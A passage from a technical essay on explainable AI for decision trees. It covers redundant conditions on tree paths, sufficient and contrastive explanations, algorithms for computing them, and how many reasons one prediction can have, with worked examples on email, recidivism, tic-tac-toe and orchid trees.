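The coverage figures give every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that never occur. They therefore don't establish Izza and colleagues' conclusion that the trees can't give users a succinct explanation for "the vast majority of data instances". The redundant paths in the ITI tree for Spambase, a data set about junk email, cover 98% of the feature space, but the share of actual emails that follow those paths could be much lower or slightly higher. The two measures happen to be close in the small email tree, where redundant paths cover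 two of the eight possible emails (25%) and four of the eighteen training examples (22%).

The largest gaps between path length and sufficient reasons are in a separate table of deep ITI trees in the 2022 paper. One path in a tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, but its sufficient reasons have only five or six conditions. However, these path lengths appear to count repeated tests of the same feature. One path for Adult has a length of 16, although the data set has only 12 features. Its shortest sufficient reason has five conditions, which seems to leave 11 redundant, but at most seven features can be redundant. Merging repeated tests, as in the recidivism example, would remove part of the gap before any check for redundancy.

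This problem does not seem to affect the percentages in the main experiment. For Letter and Pendigits, which have 16 features each, the smallest share of redundant conditions on any redundant ITI path is 6%, or one in sixteen. If repeated tests were counted separately, the smallest share would probably be lower, because the trees are 46 and 38 tests deep.

### Textbook trees and optimal trees

Izza and colleagues also examined 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and found redundant paths in all of them. In a tree from a 1982 survey by Moret, four of the five paths are redundant. The first tree in the 1984 book that introduced CART has two redundant paths out of four, like the email tree. The MediBoost tree has 13 redundant paths out of 20.

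This collection shows that the problem went unremarked in well-known examples for decades, but it isn't a random sample and isn't presented as one. Eight of the trees have only three leaves. A three-leaf tree of yes-or-no questions about different features, with two classes and no wasted test, always has a redundant path because one of the two lower leaves must have the same class as the upper leaf.

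Trees built by better learning algorithms can also have paths with unnecessary conditions. OSDT and GOSDT search for trees that provably make the best trade-off between accuracy and number of leaves, and their developers recommend them for interpretability. In the four published trees from these programs that Izza and colleagues checked, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained unnecessary conditions. One path in an OSDT tree that classifies final tic-tac-toe positions has five conditions: an x in the bottom-right and top-right squares, and no x in the center, top-left or bottom-left squares. The first two are enough. Izza and colleagues list all eight combinations of values for the other three features, and the tree gives the same class for each.

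The programs can produce redundant paths and still succeed at their task, which is to minimize the number of leaves in the whole tree. The email example shows that even the smallest possible tree can have redundant paths. These measurements remain the main evidence on the subject. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* repeated in 2025 that path explanations can be arbitrarily redundant, citing the papers from 2020 and 2022.

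### Does this make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means succinct explanations. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) extend the argument to other models commonly considered interpretable.

The argument assumes that an explanation's length matters, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*. They defend the assumption by pointing out that otherwise one could present the entire input as the explanation. This is a good reason to care about length, but it doesn't establish that an explanation has to be as short as possible. A path with five conditions, one of them redundant, is still much better than a list of 31 feature values. Limiting a tree's depth also limits the length of every explanation. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025)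 treats trees of depth k as one family of models whose decisions always have short explanations, and compares them with a new family built from short rules. A shallow tree meets that standard even if its paths contain redundant conditions. Experiments with readers would be needed to show whether people do better with the shorter rule.

A defender of trees could also object that a path and a sufficient reason serve different purposes. The path records, in order, the tests that the classifier applied to this input. The tree tested thread before it predicted "reads" for the short follow-up, and a rule that omits thread leaves out that test. Someone who wants to repair the tree, or to find out why it failed on an email with no recorded thread, needs the full path.

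The objection is correct about the route, but people usually want an explanation to show what the prediction depended on, and a redundant condition can mislead them about that. "Short, follow-up and known author" may lead a reader to think that the email's being a follow-up counted in its favor. But if only that feature changed, and the email started a new thread, the prediction would still be "reads". It would change to "skips" if the email were long or its author unknown. Darwiche and Hirth prove more generally that, with yes-or-no features, if a condition appears in every sufficient reason for a decision, changing that feature alone always changes the decision. The short email has only one sufficient reason, so this result applies to both of that reason's conditions.

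Huang and Marques-Silva discuss a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, the most severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One patient is over five years old and vomiting, has no stiff neck and no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin), and belongs to zone 0 of a three-valued feature called "zone". The tree predicts the disease, and the path contains all five of these facts, but age and zone are enough. The tree predicts meningococcal disease for every patient over five in zone 0, whatever their symptoms, which a doctor would surely want to know before relying on it. Although every condition on the path is true of the patient, including the symptoms makes this defect harder to see, because the tree appears to have weighed them.

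The measurements undermine the claim that reading a path is enough to find out what a prediction depended on, but not the claim that a person can follow the path by hand. Izza and colleagues conclude with a more moderate position than their headline suggests. They argue that trees can be called interpretable because a computer can efficiently find a sufficient reason for any prediction. In their experiments, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds for an entire IAI tree and 0.29 seconds for an entire ITI tree.

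## How can a path be reduced to the conditions that suffice?

A path rule guarantees its class because an input that satisfies it cannot follow any path to another class. A condition is worth keeping only if it helps rule out those other paths. The email tree has two paths to "skips". Comparing each with the path for a short follow-up from a known author shows which conditions rule it out.

| Path to "skips" | Features on which it conflicts with "short, follow-up, known author" |
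|---|---|
| Long | Length |
| Short, follow-up, unknown author | Author |

Two paths *conflict* on a feature if no value of that feature satisfies both. Thread is in neither list, because the "long" path doesn't test it and the other path also requires a follow-up.

Suppose a rule keeps only some of the path's conditions. If it keeps a feature from a "skips" path's list, no email that satisfies the rule can follow that path. If it keeps none, its conditions are all compatible with that path, so some email satisfies the rule but still gets "skips". The rule is sufficient exactly when the features it keeps include at least one from every list, which makes them a *hitting set* of the lists. In 2020, Izza and colleagues used this to turn the search for sufficient reasons into a search for minimal hitting sets, from which no feature can be removed without missing a list. The lists {length} and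 {author} have only one minimal hitting set, {length, author}, which gives the rule "if length is short and author is known, predict reads".

The method works the same way for features with more than two values. Izza and colleagues trained a tree on PlayTennis, a small textbook data set about whether the weather is good enough to play tennis. The tree predicts "play" if humidity is normal. If humidity is high, it predicts "play" for an overcast sky and "don't play" for rain or sun. The path "high humidity, overcast" conflicts with the only path to "don't play" in just one feature, outlook, so "overcast" is enough to guarantee the prediction "play".

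The shorter rule guarantees the tree's class but not its probability, so a reader who wants both still needs the full path. "Overcast" also covers days with normal humidity, which end in a different leaf from humid ones. That leaf predicts "play" with 83.3% confidence, while the leaf for humid, overcast days apparently predicts it with certainty.

The lists can also be built from one instance's values. A long follow-up email from an unknown author conflicts with the two paths to "reads" on {length, thread} and {length, author}. These lists have two minimal hitting sets, {length} and {thread, author}, so "long" and "follow-up from an unknown author" are both sufficient reasons for this email's prediction. The email's own path tests only length, so lists built from the path give only "long". Izza and colleagues focus on reasons within the path because these apply to every instance that follows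 it.

### Deleting conditions one at a time

Writing out every path takes a lot of space in a deep tree. A chain of ten tests, like the tree for the "or" function, has only 21 nodes, but its eleven paths contain 65 conditions in total. In the worst case, the space grows with the square of the number of nodes. Izza and colleagues avoid this by searching the tree directly:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path, and leave every feature that the path does not test free to take any value.
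2. Choose a condition that has not had its turn and free its feature.
3. Search the tree from the root. Where a node tests a free feature, follow every branch. Where it tests a fixed feature, follow only branches that admit a value allowed by the path.
4. If the search reaches a leaf of another class, restore the condition. Otherwise, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every condition has had one turn. The conditions that remain form a sufficient reason.

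The algorithm has more to do on the tic-tac-toe tree built by OSDT than on the email tree. Each test in the tic-tac-toe tree checks whether a particular square contains an x.

```
Center
├─ x ────► class 1
└─ no x ─► Top-left
           ├─ x ────► Bottom-left
           │          ├─ x ────► class 1
           │          └─ no x ─► Top-right
           │                     ├─ x ────► class 1
           │                     └─ no x ─► class 0
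           └─ no x ─► Bottom-right
                      ├─ no x ─► class 0
                      └─ x ────► Bottom-left
                                 ├─ x ────► class 1
                                 └─ no x ─► Top-right

├─ x ────► class 1

└─ no x ─► class 0
```

The longest path to class 1 has an x in the bottom-right and top-right squares and no x in the other three. Taking its conditions in order from the root gives the following result.

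| Square freed | Classes the search can reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 1 | stays free |
| Top-left | 1 | stays free |
| Bottom-right | 0 and 1 | restored |
| Bottom-left | 1 | stays free |
| Top-right | 0 and 1 | restored |

The remaining rule is "if bottom-right and top-right both contain an x, predict class 1". Hitting sets give the same rule, because the path conflicts with the three paths to class 0 on {bottom-right}, {top-right} and {top-left, top-right}, and any set that hits the first two also hits the third.

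One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add possible inputs. When the algorithm frees bottom-right, it finds an input that gets class 0. That input is still possible after the algorithm frees bottom-left, so a second attempt to drop bottom-right would fail too. Because of this property, called *monotonicity*, five conditions need only five searches, although they have 32 possible subsets.

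The order of deletion can change the result, however. For the long follow-up from an unknown author, the algorithm starts with all three values and can delete any one of them first. If it deletes length first, it has to keep the other two, which leaves "follow-up and unknown author". If it deletes thread first, it can then delete author, which leaves "long".

A path in a deep tree can contain many more sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues report a ten-test path, in a tree for the coil2000 data set, that contains 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four conditions. The deletion algorithm returns one of them, which may not be among the shortest. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder, and no efficient general method is known.

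The algorithm runs one search per feature on the path, and each search visits a node at most once, so the running time for a tree with |T| nodes and m features is at most proportional to |T| × m. Reducing every path in the tree multiplies this bound by the number of paths.

Checking whether a path has any redundant condition is faster still. In 2020, Izza and colleagues gave an algorithm that lets one feature at a time take any value and searches only the subtrees that branch off where the path tests that feature. The subtrees for different features don't overlap, so checking all the path's features takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The result doesn't show which conditions can be dropped together. In the long email above, any one of the three values can be dropped if the other two stay, but dropping all three would leave a rule that covers every email.

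### The same problem in logic

Izza and colleagues also translate the problem into logical clauses that existing solvers can handle. One set of variables records which features are free, and another records which nodes need protection because an input covered by the rule could reach them. For the short follow-up from a known author, the important clauses are:

- The length test is reachable.
- If the length test is reachable, so is the thread test.
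- If the thread test is reachable, so is the author test.
- If the length test is reachable and length is free, the "long" leaf is reachable.
- If the thread test is reachable and thread is free, the "new" leaf is reachable.
- If the author test is reachable and author is free, the "unknown" leaf is reachable.
- The "long" and "unknown" leaves are not reachable.

The first three clauses make all the tests reachable. The last clause rules out freeing length, which would make the "long" leaf reachable, and freeing author, which would make the "unknown" leaf reachable. Freeing thread makes only the "new" leaf reachable, and that leaf also predicts "reads". The solver looks for a set of free features that it cannot enlarge, and here that set is {thread}.

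Clauses like these, with at most one positive conclusion, are called *Horn clauses*. A computer can check whether a set of them is consistent in time proportional to the set's length. It can also find, in polynomial time, a set of free features to which no other feature can be added. The translation also lets a user exclude impossible combinations of feature values by adding more Horn clauses, and the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

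Both methods are fast. On trees from the IAI program, each averaged three milliseconds or less per explanation in every data set for which Izza and colleagues report times. The slowest case among the ITI trees was the Letter data set, where the tree search averaged 52 milliseconds and the Horn method 110. The Horn method was faster for 44 of 62 IAI trees and 41 of 62 ITI trees. Part of the difference may come from the programming languages, since the tree search was written in Perl and the Horn method in Python. Izza and colleagues suggest running both and stopping when one finishes.

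They say that removing redundancy takes negligible time compared with learning the tree. That is clearly right for IAI, which took 70 seconds on average to learn a tree, but ITI took only 0.1 seconds, about a third of the time needed to remove the redundancy. The longest removal took 5.4 seconds, which would be acceptable for most purposes.

### What would have to change?

Someone whose email went unread may be more interested in what would have made the tree predict "reads" than in why it predicted "skips". For this they need a *contrastive explanation*, a minimal set of features that someone could change to get a different class while leaving the rest of the instance alone. For the long follow-up from an unknown author, {length, thread} is one contrastive explanation, because a short email that starts a new thread gets "reads". The other is {length, author}.

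These are the same two sets as the email's conflict lists, because an instance can get another class only by reaching a leaf of that class, which requires satisfying every condition on the path to that leaf. The features that must change are exactly those on which the instance conflicts with the path, and changing them is enough.

Each path to another class therefore gives one candidate. Removing every candidate that contains another leaves the minimal ones, which are all the contrastive explanations. An instance has at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has paths to other classes, and a computer can list them all in polynomial time. There can be far more sufficient reasons. For example, ten contrastive explanations of two features each, with no feature in common, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal hitting sets, each of which is a sufficient reason.

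Each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons, so each collection determines the other. If a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing that explanation's features could change the class without touching the reason's conditions, and the reason would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the features outside the set cannot contain a complete one. Changing those features therefore cannot change the class, so the set is sufficient. The same argument works with the roles exchanged.

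This *duality* holds for any classifier, and it is useful for checking explanations. Consider a tic-tac-toe position with an x in all four corners but not in the center. The tree gives it class 1. Its contrastive explanations are {top-left, bottom-right} and {bottom-left, top-right}, because removing both x's from either diagonal changes the class. A sufficient reason therefore needs one corner from each pair, which gives four reasons:

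- top-left and bottom-left
- top-left and top-right
- bottom-right and bottom-left
- bottom-right and top-right

A worked example in the 2022 paper by Izza and colleagues lists only two of these, {top-left, bottom-left} and {top-right, bottom-right}. Two of the four contrastive explanations it derives from them are wrong. One of the wrong ones is {top-left, top-right}, but removing those two x's leaves the bottom corners, which are enough for class 1. The error comes from applying the duality theorem to an incomplete list, so the theorem still holds.

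Duality also gives a way to list all the sufficient reasons. A program first collects the contrastive explanations, which is quick for a tree, and then generates their minimal hitting sets one at a time. Izza and colleagues call a logic solver once for each new reason, then add a clause that stops it from finding that reason again. The process can still be slow if there are very many reasons, but a user can stop it at any point and keep those already found. Duality also implies that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so one can find all the relevant features without listing the reasons.

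A contrastive explanation derived from a path, rather than from an instance, may be only part of what a specific instance would have to change to get a different class. For example, the position with four corner x's follows the path "no x in the center, x in top-left, x in bottom-left". If we ignore squares that this path doesn't test, the contrastive explanations are {top-left} and {bottom-left}. But removing the top-left x changes the class only for positions on the path with no x in the bottom-right, so it doesn't change the class of this one.

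### Widening a condition instead of dropping it

When a feature has many values, widening a condition on it can make the rule more general without deleting the condition. If the condition is written xᵢ ∈ S, widening it means adding values to S, and deleting it is the extreme case in which S is the whole domain. In the email tree, each condition can only be kept or deleted, because each feature has only two values.

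In the recidivism tree, deletion reduces the path of the 25-year-old with two priors to conditions on priors and age, but it does not determine how strict those conditions must be. All the rules below guarantee "yes". The last column gives the number of possible combinations of feature values that each rule covers, out of 39 × 79 × 2 = 6,162.

| Rule for "yes" | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| Priors is 2 and age is 25 | 2 |
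| Priors is 2 or 3 and age is at most 25 | 32 |
| Priors is at least 2 and age is at most 25 | 592 |

The first rule uses the person's own values, the second uses the path's conditions, and the third also covers people with more than three priors. The third rule covers almost 10% of the feature space with the same number of conditions as the others, so comparing the rules by length alone would not show the improvement.

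Izza and colleagues (2022) left this kind of widening to future work, and *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) provided an algorithm for it. An *inflated explanation* is a sufficient reason with a set of allowed values for each feature, chosen so that no set can grow without losing the guarantee. The algorithm takes the features of a sufficient reason one by one. For a categorical feature, it adds each missing value in turn and keeps the value if the rule still guarantees the class.

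One of their examples is a classifier that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the color of the car. It classifies a young adult with a red car as a risk. The ordinary reason is "young adult and red", and the inflated one is "young adult or senior, and red, blue, green or black". The inflated reason shows that the car doesn't have to be red for the classifier to predict a risk.

Numerical features are harder because they may have infinitely many values. The general algorithm moves each end of the interval outward in small steps as long as the guarantee holds. In an example from Izza and colleagues, which uses a formula for student grades, a quiz mark could rise to just under 6.67 without affecting the guaranteed grade. With steps of 0.2, the algorithm stops at 6.6, so the resulting rule is correct but slightly narrower than it could be.

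Trees do not have this problem, because they compare a numerical feature with only a few thresholds. The recidivism tree treats all values from 4 to 38 priors the same, so the algorithm needs to consider only three groups: 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 4 to 38. Starting from "priors is 2 or 3 and age is at most 25", it can add the group from 4 to 38. It can't add 0 to 1, because young people with so few priors and no juvenile crimes get "no", and it can't extend age beyond 25, because older people with two or three priors also get "no".

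Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 data sets. Producing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, and 144.48 seconds on average for the slowest data set. Each check on a forest requires a logic solver, but a single tree requires only the search described above, so widening a path rule should be much faster. With two-way threshold tests, the number of groups to check is at most the number of tests in the tree plus the number of features.

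### When there is more than one widest rule

The order matters for widening, just as it does for deletion. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, discuss a medical tree that tests age and body mass index (BMI). It predicts "yes" for a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. Once they have divided each feature's values at the tree's thresholds, there is one ordinary sufficient reason:

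age at least 40 and BMI from 27 to just under 30.

This has two widest versions:

- age at least 18 and BMI at least 27
- age at least 40 and BMI at least 25

Widening the age range first gives a rule that starts at age 18, and its lower limit on BMI then can't drop below 27. Widening the BMI range first gives a different rule. A 20-year-old with a BMI of 28 satisfies only the first rule, and a 50-year-old with a BMI of 26 satisfies only the second, so reporting a single widened rule can hide part of what the tree does.

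Ji and Darwiche call these widest versions *general sufficient reasons*. They define them as rules in which no condition can be widened without losing the guarantee, and for which no other rule that meets this requirement for the instance uses only some of the same features.

The recidivism tree shows why the definition needs its second part. For a 20-year-old with five priors, "priors is at least 2 and age is at most 25" is true and can't be made any wider. But this person would get "yes" at any age, because "priors is at least 4" is sufficient by itself. Without the second part, age would appear in an explanation even though the prediction doesn't need it. Ji and Darwiche prove that, with the second part, every general sufficient reason contains exactly the features of some ordinary one, and every ordinary one has at least one such general version.

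They also show how to obtain these rules from the tree without widening conditions by trial and error. At each node, the construction follows all the branches. If the instance would not take a branch, an input covered by the rule must either stay out of that branch or satisfy the conditions that guarantee the class further down. For the 25-year-old with two priors, this works as follows:

1. At the root, the branch for more than three priors leads to "yes", so it adds no condition.
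2. At the age test, the branch for people over 25 leads to "no". Inputs have to stay out of it, which gives "age is at most 25".
3. At the test for juvenile crimes, the other branch leads to "yes" and adds nothing.
4. At the last test, the branch for zero or one prior leads to "no", which gives "priors is at least 2".

The result is the widest rule from the table. In other cases, the construction gives a formula with several alternatives, and another algorithm extracts the general sufficient reasons from it.

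Wider conditions can also reveal differences between classifiers that the ordinary sufficient reasons don't show. Ji and Darwiche compare two models that use age, weight and blood type to predict whether a patient is susceptible to a disease. Both classify Susan, who is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A, as susceptible. The ordinary sufficient reasons are the same for both models, "at least 55 and type A" and "at least 55 and overweight". After widening, one model's blood-type condition is "A or B" and the other's is "A or O". The second model also accepts normal weight in place of overweight.

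Contrastive explanations have a similar weakness when features have many values, because an ordinary contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to its features will change the prediction. For Susan and the first model, one such explanation is {weight, blood type}. There are six ways to change both features, but only three change the prediction. For example, switching to normal weight and type AB changes it, but switching to underweight and type B does not.

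Ji and Darwiche therefore define *general necessary reasons*, which specify changes that always alter the prediction. One of Susan's is "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". This is false only if she has type O and her weight is normal or under, and either combination changes the prediction. In the BMI example, knowing that BMI matters isn't enough to tell which values would change the prediction. Raising BMI from 28 to 32 leaves the prediction at "yes", but lowering it below 25 at the same age always changes the prediction.

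Widening a person's values to the path's conditions before deleting any conditions can hide some reasons. Consider a 20-year-old with two priors who committed juvenile crimes. The person's path in the recidivism tree is "priors at most 3, age at most 25, juvenile crimes", and deletion reduces it to "age at most 25 and juvenile crimes". The person's own values give another reason, "age is 20 and priors is 2". Deletion can't find this reason from the path, because the path's condition on priors also admits 0 and 1, which are not enough for "yes" without juvenile crimes.

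This is a counterexample to Izza and colleagues' claim in the 2022 paper that the sufficient reasons of a path correspond one to one with those of any instance that follows it, as long as both use only the path's features. The claim is true for yes-or-no features, where a path's condition allows only the instance's own value, but it can fail when a condition allows several values. Ji and Darwiche make a related objection with a tree of their own, in which no path yields one of the instance's general sufficient reasons. To find every reason for one person's prediction, it is safer to start from that person's values, remove the unneeded conditions and then widen the rest. *Coverage*, the share of instances to which a rule applies, can also be built into the definition of an explanation, as in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), which favors explanations that cover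 more instances.

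## Which rule should be reported when several suffice?

The email tree predicts "skips" for a long follow-up from an unknown author. This prediction has two sufficient reasons, "long" and "follow-up and unknown author". Only "long" lies on the path this email follows.

A short email that starts a new thread and comes from a known author also has two sufficient reasons for "reads", "short and new" and "short and known author", but the path gives only the first. The remaining six kinds of email have one reason each. In larger trees, predictions with several reasons are common, and a single prediction can have billions.

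### Reasons on the path and off it

Izza and colleagues named this distinction in 2020. A *path-restricted* reason uses only features tested on the instance's path, while a *path-unrestricted* reason may use any feature. For the long follow-up from a stranger, "long" is path-restricted, but "follow-up and unknown author" is not.

In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues considered only reasons on the path, because these hold for every instance that follows it. For the tic-tac-toe position with an x in every corner, "bottom-right and top-right" is a sufficient reason off the path, but many other positions that follow the same path have no x in those two squares. A path-restricted reason also needs to be computed only once per path, and this can be done before anyone asks about a particular instance.

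*ReasonX* adds an argument about partly known inputs. If we know only that an email is a short follow-up, the tree might predict either class, so *ReasonX* objects that there is no single prediction for a sufficient reason to explain. The two possible paths still provide a rule for each case. But partial knowledge can also favor reasons that are not tied to one path. If we know that an email is a follow-up from an unknown author but not how long it is, it could follow either of two paths, both of which predict "skips". The rule "follow-up and unknown author" covers both cases, while each path rule covers only one.

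The main objection to the restriction is that it makes the explanation depend on the order of the tests. A tree that tested author and thread before length could make the same predictions, but this email's path would then give "follow-up and unknown author" instead of "long". Ji and Darwiche avoid this dependence by defining reasons from the class that a model gives each input, regardless of the model's structure. I think the choice should depend on who is asking. A developer reviewing a tree leaf by leaf needs rules that hold across a leaf, whereas someone affected by one decision has no special interest in the other inputs that reach the same leaf.

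### How many reasons can one prediction have?

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, proved that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their example is a full tree in which every node tests a different yes-or-no feature. At each of the lowest tests, the value 1 leads to class 1 and the value 0 to class 0. For the instance whose features are all 1, the count goes as follows:

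1. A tree with a single test has one sufficient reason, namely that the tested feature is 1.
2. In a deeper tree, a reason can keep the root's condition. It then needs a reason for the subtree that the instance enters.
3. Alternatively, it can leave the root's feature undefined. An input could then go either way, so it needs a reason for each of the two subtrees.
4. If each subtree has s reasons, step 2 gives s possibilities and step 3 gives s × s, for a total of s(s + 1).

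Trees with one to six levels of tests have 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 reasons, respectively, for this one prediction. A tree with seven levels has 127 features and more than ten trillion reasons, although the path has only seven conditions. None of those seven conditions is redundant, so the path rule is the only path-restricted reason.

For n features, Audemard and colleagues give a lower bound of (3/2)^((n+1)/2), rounded down, on the number of reasons. They state it for every instance, but step 3 works only if both subtrees give the instance the same class. Other instances can have far fewer reasons.

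Even the smallest sufficient reasons can be very numerous. In a second construction, the tests form a chain. At every test but the last, the value 1 continues along the chain, and the value 0 leads to a side test of a feature that occurs nowhere else. For the instance with only 1s, a reason can deal with each of these tests by fixing either the feature on the chain or the one in the side test. A chain of k tests therefore has 2^(k−1) sufficient reasons, all with k conditions. With 21 tests and 41 features, that makes more than a million smallest reasons. (The paper's proposition prints the count as 2^√(n−1), but its proof gives 2^((n−1)/2).)

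Trees learned from data can also have numbers like these. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 data sets and explained up to 100 test instances per tree. For one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree's prediction has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. The two they print as examples differ on many pixels. The selected results below are medians over the instances they explained.

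| Data set | Conditions in one reason | Conditions found in every reason | Conditions found in at least one | Sufficient reasons | Smallest sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Contraceptive | 11 | 8 | 25 | 20.5 | 2 |
| Recidivism | 14 | 6 | 60 | 10,387 | 2 |
| Spambase | 15 | 9 | 68 | 15,712 | 4 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 19 | 8 | 93.5 | 14,849,376 | 32 |
| Lending loan | 16 | 8 | 226 | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 |

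These trees are much larger than the ones people usually have in mind when they call trees interpretable. The learning program had no depth limit, and the recidivism trees averaged almost 14,000 nodes. The counts also treat each numerical threshold as a separate feature, so two reasons that differ only in their age cutoff are counted separately. A shallow tree would have fewer reasons, but the email tree shows that even three tests can leave more than one to choose from.

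### Choosing the smallest reason

An obvious choice is a smallest sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues argue that the fewer features a reason fixes, the more information it gives about the decision. With yes-or-no features, removing a condition doubles the number of possible inputs that the rule covers. "Long" covers four of the eight possible emails, and "follow-up and unknown author" covers two. But several reasons can tie for smallest. The short email in a new thread from a known author has two reasons with two conditions each, and in the table the median number of smallest reasons is never below two.

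Finding a smallest reason can also be hard. Deleting unnecessary conditions one at a time quickly gives a reason that cannot be reduced further, but a different reason may be much shorter. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree's prediction has a sufficient reason with at most k conditions is NP-complete. By this measure, trees are harder to explain than linear models such as perceptrons, for which it is enough to rank the features by how strongly they support the prediction and check whether the top k suffice.

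The proof translates a known hard problem about networks into a problem about trees. The network consists of points joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same point. The task is to choose as few points as possible so that every unchosen point has an arrow from a chosen one. For example, if one arrow goes from A to B and three more go from B to C, D and E, choosing A and B is enough.

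The corresponding tree has one yes-or-no feature for each point:

1. The tree tests the points in reverse order, here E, D, C, B, A, and continues as long as each value is 1. If all are 1, it predicts class 1.
2. If a point has the value 0, the tree tests the points with arrows to it. It predicts class 1 if any of those is 1, and class 0 otherwise.
3. The instance to explain has the value 1 everywhere.

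A rule that fixes some points at 1 leaves the others free to be 0. The rule guarantees class 1 exactly when every free point has an arrow from a fixed one, so the sufficient reasons with the fewest conditions are the smallest solutions to the network problem. An algorithm that always found these reasons quickly would also solve the network problem quickly.

In the example, "A and B are 1" is the smallest reason. If the deletion algorithm drops B first, it ends with "A, C, D and E are 1" and can't drop any of those four conditions. With a hundred points in place of C, D and E, this second reason would have 101 conditions, while the smallest would still have two. The instance's path tests every feature, so restricting the search to the path doesn't make the problem easier.

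The difficulty is specific to finding the smallest reason. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), which studies models that combine several trees, shows that this problem remains hard even for a single tree. Finding one irreducible reason, however, takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. Barceló and colleagues find the smallest *contrastive* explanation in linear time by working up from the leaves and recording at each node the smallest number of changes that would lead to another class.

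Kozachinskiy proved a stronger negative result for rules that only have to hold for most completions. Take any small ε above zero and a tree with n features. The task is to tell apart two very different situations:

- Some set of at most n^ε features guarantees the class for at least a share 1 − ε of the completions.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features guarantees it even for a share ε.

With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, that would mean distinguishing a case where ten features give the right class 75% of the time from one where at least 9,990 are needed to give it even 25% of the time. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for all trees unless SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, has an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The theorem concerns growth as n increases, so these numbers are only an illustration.

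The theorem doesn't rule out good approximations for rules without exceptions. A smallest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set of the instance's conflict lists, one for each path to another class. A standard greedy method repeatedly picks the feature that occurs in the most lists not yet hit. For m lists, its result is at most 1 + ln m times the smallest size, or about eight times for a thousand lists. In the network example, it picks B and then A, which together form a smallest sufficient reason.

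In practice, the exact problem is often manageable. Audemard and colleagues used a solver to drop as many conditions as possible while keeping the rule sufficient. The median time to list all the smallest reasons exceeded one second on only two data sets, although some instances in three others had more than 10,000 such reasons. They also ran the simple deletion algorithm on the path's conditions. In eleven of the twelve data sets they report in detail, the median length of its result matched that of the smallest reason, and in the twelfth it was 14 conditions rather than 13. So restricting the rule to the path's conditions usually added little length, and the theoretical worst cases are a poor guide to typical trees.

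### Describing all the reasons together

Instead of picking one reason, a program can summarize them all. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that separates *Cattleya* orchids from other orchids using four yes-or-no features:

- x₁: the flowers are fragrant
- x₂: the plant has one or two leaves
- x₃: the flowers are large
- x₄: the plant is sympodial, meaning that each new shoot grows from the base of an earlier one

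A plant with all four properties counts as a *Cattleya*, and its path tests all four. The sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}. A condition is *necessary* if it occurs in every sufficient reason and *relevant* if it occurs in at least one. Here x₄ is necessary and all four conditions are relevant.

The necessary and relevant conditions are easy to list for a tree, even when there are too many sufficient reasons to write out. A condition is necessary if it forms a contrastive explanation by itself, and relevant if it occurs in any contrastive explanation. The plant's contrastive explanations are {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, so x₄ is necessary and all four conditions are relevant. Another MNIST image in the study has 19,115,685 sufficient reasons but only 94 relevant conditions, six of which are necessary.

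*Explanatory importance* is a finer measure, defined as the share of sufficient reasons that contain a condition. For the orchid, x₄ scores 1 and the other three conditions score 1/2 each. Audemard and colleagues use these scores to color the pixels of a digit, which summarizes millions of reasons in one picture. Computing the scores requires counting the reasons, which a counting program did within 100 seconds per instance for all but three of the 90 data sets. However, the measure gives every reason the same weight, regardless of its length. Fragrance scores no higher than having one or two leaves, even though fragrance settles the class when combined with only one other condition and the leaf condition must be combined with two.

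None of these measures shows which conditions work together. For that, Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason*, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For the orchid, it is

x₄ and (x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)).

The tree predicts "skips" for a long follow-up from an unknown author. The email's length is sufficient for this prediction, and so is the fact that it is a follow-up from an unknown author. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. We can therefore say that the tree predicts "reads" for a short follow-up from a known author because the email is short and the author is known. For the long follow-up, we can say only that its length is one reason, and that the prediction would still be "skips" if the email were short, because it is a follow-up from an unknown author.

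A formula joining billions of reasons with "or" would be useless to a reader, as Audemard and colleagues point out. But the same formula can be much shorter when written as a list of requirements, one for each contrastive explanation. The orchid's complete reason then becomes "x₄, and (x₁ or x₂), and (x₁ or x₃)". *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) derives complete reasons directly from trees in an efficient form. In the experiments with 3s and 8s, no image had more than 107 contrastive explanations, although some had more than ten trillion sufficient reasons. A hundred requirements is still a lot to read, but a program can easily store and check them. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) extends this work to forests. For the disease example with Susan, it gives two requirements: she is at least 55, and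 she is overweight or has blood type A.

### Letting the user ask

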